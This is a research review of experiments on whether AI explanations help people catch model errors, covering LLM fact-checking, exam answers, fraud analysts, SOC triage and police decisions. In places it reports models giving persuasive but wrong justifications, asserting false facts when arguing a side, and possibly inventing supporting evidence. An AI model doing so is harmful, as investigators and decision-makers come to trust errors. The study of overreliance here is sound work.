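People may accept an AI's advice because agreeing is easy, so a system can make them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it, while others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

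| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Explained advice with a delay or extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The delay or extra step prevented some of the harm, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have alone. Overall accuracy barely changed because people also benefited less from correct advice. Judging by the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. This trade-off would be worthwhile for a fraud unit if wrongly freezing a payment does much more harm than missing a correct flag, but not if the reverse is true.

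These figures combine the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show how much deciding first achieves by itself. Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations caused the overreliance. Deciding first also doesn't eliminate overreliance. Most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed made people decide first, and people in such experiments still gave up correct judgements.

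The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy thinking hard improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. The others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved clearly at finding the ingredient, so the evidence for this difference is mixed. An agency could check this by recording how often each analyst's first decision differs from the final one.

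### Learning from outcomes

In most experiments, people never find out whether they were right, which makes it hard for them to learn when an explanation is misleading. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. A typical study had one session, 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

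| Conditions with explanations | Number of results | Difference from the better of the two alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The difference between the two rows was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

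The evidence for this is weak. None of the studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to, so the difference may instead reflect easier tasks or better-matched AI systems in the studies with feedback. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, but having only 24 results limits what these adjustments can show.

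When Bansal and colleagues had people judge beer or book reviews, everyone received feedback after each answer, but those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Feedback may have helped both groups beat the AI without making the explanations useful. To separate the effects of explanations and feedback, an experiment would need four groups, given only explanations, only feedback, both, or neither.

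Feedback is also harder to provide in an investigation. If an investigator freezes a genuine payment, the supplier will soon complain, but if an analyst closes a real attack as a false alarm, nobody may notice for months. Live cases would therefore teach staff more about some mistakes than others. An agency could avoid this by having staff practise on closed cases with known outcomes, including cases that the model got wrong.

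### What the older experiments leave out

Most of this evidence predates current language models. Vaccaro and colleagues included experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the same experiments in 2026. Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa, an early language model that they trained to classify reviews and choose answers. People wrote the arguments for the law questions. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI systems, as did Vasconcelos and colleagues.

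Haag's recent analysis covers only attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples, so its gain of 0.09 can't be applied to a chatbot that writes several fluent paragraphs about an email and answers questions about them. The chatbot might make checking easier by finding the relevant bank record, or harder by giving the investigator more claims to check.

The findings about effort and incentives depend less on the technology, since reading and checking still take time. How well models perform relative to people has changed more. If a current model is better than the investigator at a task, the closest guide is the older results for strong AI systems, where involving a person usually lowered accuracy. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so the investigator has fewer chances to learn when to overrule it.

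## Do explanations written by language models help people catch errors?

A language model's explanation usually does more to make people accept its answer than to help them notice that the answer is wrong. The size of this effect varies a lot between experiments, which also differ in what participants could check the explanation against.

### When ChatGPT was convincingly wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each worker judged 20 claims, which were hard because other workers had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs, both the paragraphs and the explanation, and two ChatGPT explanations arguing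 opposite sides.

On average, the explanation seemed as good as the paragraphs and much quicker to use. People were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the paragraphs and 59% with the claim alone. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and the averages don't show how often people were right on those claims.

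| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who had only the explanation could check it against what they already knew or look for contradictions within it. When they caught an error, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted its verdict. For example, one claim said that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

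The fall from 49% to 35% may overstate the harm done by ChatGPT's reasons. People who saw only the claim didn't know ChatGPT's verdict, and no group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone may have caused some of the fall. The model was also GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A current model would make fewer mistakes on these claims, but its mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

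### Readers with no way to check

A juror or manager often can't check a technical answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation with maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who could follow an argument about the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

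| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

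The explanations mainly led people to accept more right answers, while acceptance of wrong ones (the last column), which Palod and colleagues call "false trust", barely changed. They conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but their own figures don't support this, because false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest in a footnote that these people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The best result for catching errors was the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with arguments for and against, which is about seven judgements in 100 and could easily be chance.

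The ratings are more worrying. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, with instructions to defend the answer.

### Changing the tone

If fluent arguments mislead people, a supplier might ask the model for a more neutral tone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. A quarter saw nothing more, and the rest also read an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. They could compare the explanation with the table, but the table didn't show whether the student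 had passed.

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the predictions and reduce accuracy. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the four groups. Reliance did, but only the neutral explanation clearly raised it above the level for the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive version raised reliance less, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off, and it also slowed decisions.

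A neutral tone is therefore not a safeguard. Everyone also learned the correct answer after each decision, but this feedback did not solve the problem, at least over 20 decisions. The results were similar for both kinds of prediction, although GPT-4o was more accurate about incomes than about students.

### An explanation in place of the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, studied a task much closer to checking a summary of a case file. A model had extracted five items from each of three articles about endangered animals, such as the study's location and main finding. The 162 participants, recruited online from the general public, had to mark each item correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the items were incorrect. For instance, one article reported that feeding predators reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the incorrect version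 of this item gave a 35% rise in breeding success.

One group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the item. The last group saw a model's explanation of the item but not the article, so they had nothing to check the explanation against.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
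| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Items accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct items accepted (implied) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Incorrect items accepted (implied) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The last two rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates, given that 30% of items were incorrect. Irons and colleagues also tested accuracy on the incorrect items directly and found it significantly lower with explanations, though overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People given explanations also trusted the extraction model more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those given the article.

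The experiment probably overstates the harm that an honestly labelled explanation would do. Participants read that a different AI would check each item and say whether it was correct, so it was fairly reasonable for them to accept an answer that this seemingly independent checker appeared to approve. In fact, the researchers had told that AI to justify the item, although it sometimes objected anyway.

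Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple facts such as a location, but for lists and summaries it was clearly higher with the full article than with the explanation. This comparison was exploratory, but the result makes sense because one sentence can settle where a study took place, while a summary may depend on several pages. Summaries of the contents of seized phones would also be among the harder items to check.

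### Evidence in the same window

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking study that is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, reports the most encouraging result. In the study, 208 people each saw eight claims with a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. One group got no explanation, one got an explanation of the verdict, and one got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

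| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Documents opened | 83% | 57% | 55% |

None of the differences in use of the verdict was statistically significant. But with about 70 people in each group and four wrong verdicts per person, the four-point rise from 35.5% to 39.5% has a margin of error of at least eight points, so the true rise could still be 12 points.

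All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Participants named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But they opened fewer documents when they had an explanation to read (bottom row of the table), which is concerning even though it didn't measurably harm their decisions here.

The design also encouraged caution. In early trials, participants had to say whether each claim was true or false, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues changed the question so that people would pay attention to the AI's output. The new question let anyone with doubts choose "do more research" without penalty, which an investigator with a payment deadline cannot do.

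### Recommendations to reject

Having the evidence on screen did not protect people from errors in a field experiment at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 less experienced screeners made about 3,000 decisions on 48 real submissions to a global health competition. They worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. In every condition they could read the complete application, but had a 2.5-minute timer.

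Three of the criteria were largely factual, such as whether the team had built a prototype. The other two required judgement, such as whether the submission was good enough to send to an outside reviewer.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed by screeners alone | With the bare recommendation | With the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
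| Fail on a matter of judgement | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The rationale made a detectable difference only in the last row, where it increased compliance by another 11.5 points. Screeners could check in the application whether a prototype existed, but not whether the idea was good enough. Recommendations to reject swayed experts and other screeners about equally.

Some of those rejections also depended on the pass threshold the researchers chose. GPT-4 gave each submission a percentage score on each criterion, and Lane and colleagues required 75% to pass, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary", because the organisers wanted to eliminate more than half of the entries.

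Compliance is harmful only if the recommendations are bad, and the findings on decision quality have changed between versions of the study. The first version reports that screeners with bare recommendations chose better submissions, judging by outside ratings, than either of the other groups. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners in both AI groups did better than those working alone, but that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version, rationales led screeners to reject more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than those without AI, but in none of them did adding rationales improve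 decisions.

MIT Solve still uses AI for screening. In its own summary, it says the tool halved screening time in 2025, but warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unusual ideas.

### Does access to evidence explain the difference?

Having evidence to check probably explains only part of why Warren and colleagues found so little harm. Their study had no group without documents, so it can't show what effect the documents had. We can roughly compare it with the exam problems, because everyone in both studies saw the model's answer whether or not they got an explanation. An explanation of the verdict raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.0 points when people had documents to check, and an argument for the answer raised it by 3.8 points when they had nothing to check. Both increases could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that explanations do more harm when evidence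 is missing.

People accepted fewer wrong answers overall in the study with documents, about 36% compared with 54%. The documents may well have contributed, but so may easier questions and the free option of doing more research.

In the two experiments that found large effects, the groups differed in more than whether they saw explanations. In the ChatGPT experiment, the people without explanations didn't see a verdict either. In the data extraction experiment, the people with explanations had no access to the article, so the result shows that an explanation is a poor replacement for the source, but not that adding an explanation to the source is harmful.

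Si and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because some of their participants had both the paragraphs and the explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, its explanation lowered accuracy by 14 points among people without the paragraphs (from 49% to 35%) and by 11 points among people with them (from 54% to 43%). The paragraphs hardly reduced the harm, though these figures are very imprecise because each group had only 16 people. The ten paragraphs also total nearly 1,900 words, so a tired reader might well prefer to read the explanation.

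The MIT Solve results fit Fok and Weld's argument about verifiable answers. A reader can check a bank record to find out whether an account number is new, but reading a whole chat history under time pressure may not settle whether its tone is suspicious. A well-written rationale is most likely to sway the reader on questions like the second.

### Closing an alert

A recommendation to reject a submission is like a recommendation to close a security alert. A rejected submission leaves the competition, and a closed alert may receive no further review. Outside judges can still turn down a submission that passes, and another analyst will usually look at an escalated alert. If rationales make analysts more willing to close alerts, the additional mistakes will be the ones least likely to be discovered.

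This is an inference from people who screened health ventures, and none of these experiments tested it on analysts. Unlike the screeners, analysts can search the logs for more evidence. The comparison is strongest when the model's rationale is a judgement, such as that the activity looks normal for this user, and weakest when a quick check can settle the alert, such as checking whether an administrator ran a particular script.

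Without review, analysts would also be unable to learn how far to trust the model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with a chatbot, and then reconsider their answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one with the perfect record was no more persuasive, at 38%.

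The first of these experiments used psychology students, and real models aren't wrong every time. But without feedback, the errors of a model that is only sometimes wrong should be even harder to notice. Conversations were much more persuasive than a one-line hint, so an analyst who can question the model about an alert isn't necessarily less likely to be misled than one who reads a fixed explanation.

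A security team could send a random sample of closed alerts to a second analyst who hasn't seen the model's explanation. This would show how many attacks the team is missing and give the first analyst feedback they wouldn't otherwise get on closed alerts.

### What the remedies cost

Source passages and two-sided arguments help people catch more errors than a one-sided explanation does, but they also lead people to reject more right answers. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model is wrong.

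| Replacing a one-sided explanation with | Study | Gain when the model is wrong | Loss when the model is right | Accuracy improves if the model is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source passages | Si and colleagues | 19 points | 8 points | 30% of the time |
| Source passages | Irons and colleagues | about 40 points | about 14 points | 26% of the time |
| Two-sided arguments | Si and colleagues | 21 points | 14 points | 40% of the time |
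| Two-sided arguments | Palod and colleagues | 11 points | 6 points | 36% of the time |

Few agencies would use a model that was wrong 26% of the time, let alone 40%. These remedies are therefore justified only if missing an error does more harm than rejecting a right answer. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and people respond as they did in these experiments, source passages are worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does at least seven or eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For two-sided arguments, the ratio must be at least 11 to 13. The harm from a missed attack or a false accusation could easily exceed either ratio, but the harm from a mislabelled document in a large archive probably wouldn't.

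Another drawback of two-sided arguments is that the model has to argue for something false. When Si and colleagues told ChatGPT to support the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, it stated that he ranks third, although he ranks fifth. For the fraud email, an argument that the message is genuine would be valuable if it mentioned a letter in which the supplier announced a change of bank, but dangerous if the model had invented the letter. An agency that uses two-sided arguments should therefore require a source for every factual statement on both sides.

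Participants sometimes got a useful signal when ChatGPT agreed with the point it was supposed to dispute, so that both explanations supported the same answer. They relied on this in 27% of the responses that Si and colleagues analysed.

Similarly, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained visible inconsistencies. On the exam problems, when readers found the model's full reasoning unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers. They judged 67% of the answers correctly in these cases, compared with 56% when they found the reasoning helpful. An agency shouldn't hide inconsistencies by showing only a polished summary. But it can't depend on them to reveal errors, since a better model will contradict itself less often and may still be wrong.

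Explaining the model's uncertainty in words has not yet been shown to help. Warren and colleagues' version lowered the use of wrong verdicts from 35.5% to 32.1%, which could be chance, and some participants found it confusing. In one confusing example, a document said that a professor had *not* claimed that windmills never repay the energy used to build them. The explanation listed that sentence as evidence against the claim and a fragment of the same sentence as evidence for it.

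Source passages are the best supported of these remedies, and they take less time to read than a full document. In the data extraction experiment, people took about eight seconds longer per item with source passages than with explanations, which adds about 13 minutes per 100 items. For complicated summaries, the full source should also be available, since three paragraphs may leave out something important.

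How the system presents the source matters too. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, only 10–28% of people followed a link to a source on another page. Their own participants had the documents in the same window, but without the writers' names, which the researchers had removed to avoid bias. Some participants then judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics. Investigators should see the sender, date and device record beside each passage, so that they don't assume a document is reliable because it contains numbers.

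## What happens when security analysts and police officers get explanations?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, online workers or members of the public. Analysts and police officers bring their own training and opinions to a case, so they may treat an explanation differently. Researchers have studied them less, often by asking what they want from explanations without observing how they use them.

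### What they say they want

Dutch police employees who use a text classifier care most that its explanations are usable and useful, according to *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (2024). They care less about whether the explanations are interpretable or understandable. "Useful" here means that users consider the explanations useful, not that their decisions measurably improved. In *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), staff at a law enforcement agency asked for accuracy and adaptability as well as justification.

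*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centers and interviewed 24. When an alert first arrives, the interviewees wanted a short summary, the known signs of an attack and a next step. They rarely mentioned charts of feature scores, but they wanted context, such as how the system had arrived at a percentage or how one alert related to others. Threat hunters, who have more time to investigate, wanted more detail about the model's internals than the staff who sort incoming alerts.

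Participants also said they would accept outputs from a less accurate system if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst argued that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience when to ignore it. This argument omits the harm that wrong information could do in the other 40%, and analysts may learn little from experience when they get no feedback on the alerts they close. Nobody has tested whether participants would accept lower accuracy in practice, but a supplier could exploit this willingness by improving a product's explanations instead of its accuracy.

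Rastogi and colleagues propose that trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls with too much. They drew this curve by scoring interview remarks for trust and detail, so it can't show how much detail leads to the best decisions.

### How well analysts explain their own decisions

Analysts often can't give the right reason for a correct decision, even without AI. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from their own SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real problem and to write down why. They used their normal tools, which did not include AI.

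| What had happened | Analysts who classified it correctly | Analysts who also explained it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled scan for weaknesses looked like an attack | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic set off alerts | 11 | 1 |
| A computer tried to contact an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows was checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| An unstable Wi-Fi connection repeated its transmissions | 9 | 3 |
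| Security software quarantined a malicious script | 10 | 4 |

Analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly and, by the paper's totals, explained 22 of those 60 correctly, although the last column of the table adds up to 23. The text gives the share as 37%, which is 22 of 60. The abstract gives 39%, which matches 22 of the 57 correct decisions that came with any explanation.

The marking was strict. The answer "The security software recognised it as malicious" didn't count, because it would be true of any such alert. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but worded it badly. The analysts also had only five minutes per case and worked without the colleagues they would normally consult. The share would probably differ in another SOC, but the gap between deciding and explaining is too large for these factors to account for all of it.

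Good explanations were not reliably associated with experience or confidence. Many analysts complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's device database. A tool that fetched the right record might therefore help them more than one that described how a model had assessed the alert.

An analyst who is right about an alert but can't say why may copy the model's reason into the incident report, where a manager or a court will read it as the analyst's own. To check that reason, the analyst would have to do the same search through the records that many of these analysts found difficult.

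### Advice that officers already agree with

The experiments with lay people mostly raised concerns about overreliance. Police officers may instead tend to accept advice when it confirms what they already think.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock AI system with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three invented scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose which of two places to block to stop the offenders escaping. The system recommended one of them. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would normally choose. After the robbery, for example, most would expect a fast car to head for the motorway. The recommendation either matched or contradicted this judgement, and some recommendations came with a short reason, such as that robbers often flee by motorway. The officers gave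 294 responses.

| Average trust in the recommendation (1 to 7) | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| It contradicted officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations more when they matched their own judgment, by about 0.4 points after allowing for several answers from the same person (p = .003). Explanations raised trust by about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance (p = .328). The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40, so the experiment doesn't rule out that explanations raise trust as much as agreement does.

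Explanations seem to have had more effect when the advice was unwelcome, raising trust by a quarter of a point, but this difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, because an officer who already knows that robbers use the motorway learns nothing from being told.

Part of the effect of agreement comes from the questionnaire itself. Officers had to answer whether the system gave a correct recommendation, and an officer who prefers the other location is unlikely to say yes. Officers with more trust were also more likely to follow the advice (p = .045), but many of them might have chosen the same place without it. The study had a group that saw no recommendation, which could have shown how many, but Selten and colleagues left it out of the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses.

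They conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing view. But trusting advice more when it agrees with you isn't always a bias. Suppose an officer and a system each choose the right one of two locations 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The officer should trust matching advice more, because they are right about 84% of the time when they agree, while the officer is right only half the time when they disagree.

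The reasoning fails if the officer and the system tend to make the same mistakes. A system trained on police records may have learned where officers usually look, and its agreement with an officer is then much weaker evidence of where the offender went. The scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers' habit would help or harm them.

Looking for confirmation and relying too much on the model cause different harms. An overreliant detective who thinks the fraud email is genuine defers to the model when it scores the email 0.92. A detective who looks for confirmation ignores the score, which is good if the model is wrong and bad if it is right. If both the detective and the model wrongly suspect the supplier, either habit leads to a frozen payment. The usual measures of reliance leave out cases where the person and the model agree from the start, so they would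 miss the harm that looking for confirmation does in those cases.

Making officers decide before they see the model's output gives them some protection against overreliance, but it may also make them more likely to defend their initial decision.

### Retired officers and patrol hotspots

In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 online workers with no police experience to choose where to send a police patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose a location, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision. The assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or both.

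Among the retired officers, trust averaged 61 for those given both kinds of explanation and 41 in the other groups, on a scale from −100 to 100. The officers' decisions did not improve. Among the online workers, the type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust. No explanation improved appropriate trust among the officers or the online workers. The researchers measured appropriate trust partly by whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice.

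The officers' rise in trust is very weak evidence, because the 12 officers were split into four groups of about three. The lack of improvement among the online workers is more informative, since each of their groups had 45 people.

The "correct" locations were part of the experiment's design, because nobody can know where a patrol would have done the most good. On average, officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds and online workers in three. The assistant was right in four rounds and the investigation notes in five, so anyone who always followed the notes would have beaten both averages. The result is some evidence of how people handle conflicting advice, but it shows little about real patrols.

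Half of the officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the recommendation, although the procedure required them to make a first choice before seeing it. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that officers used the assistant to confirm their own judgement. Twelve of the online workers said they accepted the answer when an explanation was hard to follow. This overreliance fits the earlier finding that people check an AI's answer only when checking is easy.

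*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a 2025 chapter that draws on research at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, describes explanations as one of several influences on whether officers rely on AI appropriately. It argues that an explanation should give an officer grounds to follow a recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. Forced-choice experiments don't let participants cross-check.

### Explanations that analysts barely used

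Researchers show explanations to participants in experiments, but a busy analyst may never open one. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States added software to a cybersecurity operations team's tools to record how analysts used explanations. In this pilot, the analysts made little use of them and their decisions were no more accurate.

The pilot can't show whether the explanations would have helped analysts who read them, but it shows a problem that laboratory studies miss. An agency can easily check for this problem by logging how often its staff open an explanation before closing an alert.

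### Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts

Two experiments on payment fraud come closest to a direct test. Both involved the same three professional analysts and the same online retailer, but led to different conclusions.

The retailer's model was a random forest rather than a language model. A random forest combines many decision trees. The model scored each order for fraud, and the retailer automatically accepted orders with low scores and rejected those with high scores. The analysts decided most of the orders in between. They worked first with the order's details alone, then with the score as well, and finally with an explanation that listed the six features that had affected the score most. The explanations came from three methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for decision trees.

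Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the first experiment. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran the second, which they changed to be more like the analysts' real work. Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, employed most of the first team and four of the nine members of the second.

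| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| Details, score and a sham explanation | Not tested | 81.2–82.7% | 9.0–9.7% | 56–62 |

In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score made them faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down without improving anything. The times for 2022 include ten minutes for each order that an analyst passed to a senior colleague.

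The conclusions differ less than they seem to, because the apparent benefit of explanations in 2021 was not statistically significant. It depended on the low accuracy of 51.0% with the score alone, which was measured on only 200 orders and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Jesus and colleagues report in their results that the benefit was not significant, but state in their abstract that all the explanations improved accuracy over the score alone.

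The mix of orders also changed. Jesus and colleagues selected orders so that half were fraudulent, but the true rate in this group was 15%. Analysts who are used to the real rate approve most orders, which lowers their accuracy when half are fraudulent. The change in mix doesn't explain the whole difference, because explanations would still have appeared to help at the true rate. With 15% fraud, if the analysts had caught fraud and blocked genuine orders at their 2021 rates, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details, 72% with the score, and 78–80% with explanations.

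The bigger change was among analysts using the score alone, who wrongly blocked about 20% of genuine orders in 2021 and 12% in 2022. The more realistic mix may have improved their judgement, they may have got better with practice, or the 2021 figure may have been high by chance. Several things changed between the two experiments, so comparing them can't separate these possibilities.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a measure of money. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every order would be 85% accurate, which is better than any group managed. Their measure counts what each mistake costs the retailer:

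$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\times\text{genuine orders blocked}+3\times\text{fraudulent orders approved}}{4\times\text{all genuine orders}}$$

Each term is the total value of those orders in dollars. A genuine order counts for four times its value, once for the sale and three times for the customer's future business. Blocking it loses 0.8 times its value on average, because many customers pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, since the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. If all orders were worth the same, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, a larger loss than any group in the table had.

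The measure matters because the LIME group had the highest accuracy of any group (83.2%) but also the highest loss (11.6%), although neither figure differed significantly from the result with the score alone. The researchers set the costs after the experiment, partly by consulting the analysts, and a different retailer would need different ones.

The sham explanations listed randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. Analysts recognised that these explanations were poor and rated the information much lower, but performed about as well as they did with real ones. Real explanations raised analysts' confidence. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

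Explanations may have made analysts worse at catching fraud. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38–41% with explanations, but each group had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the difference could be due to chance. Explanations also came last in both experiments, so their effect can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue.

Explanations may have been of little use on these orders. Analysts mostly saw scores between 500 and 617 out of 1,000, the range in which the model's result was inconclusive, and a detailed explanation doesn't make such a score more certain. The analysts asked instead for things like the outcomes of similar orders or a screen that displayed the relevant details more prominently.

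The second experiment deserves more weight because it was larger, was more realistic and had a sham comparison. It is good evidence that lists of features did not greatly help these three analysts. It can't rule out the small average gain found in pooled experiments, and it didn't test written explanations.

### Two experiments with better results

The style of explanation made a large difference in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025). Its only author is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. In the experiment, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts with an AI recommendation, four alerts for each style.

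| | Confidence bar | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Confidence bar with optional reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

The last style did best on accuracy, though not significantly better than the counterfactual. It also suits the analysts in the SOC interviews, who wanted the essentials first and detail on request. Participants read the written reasons fastest, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

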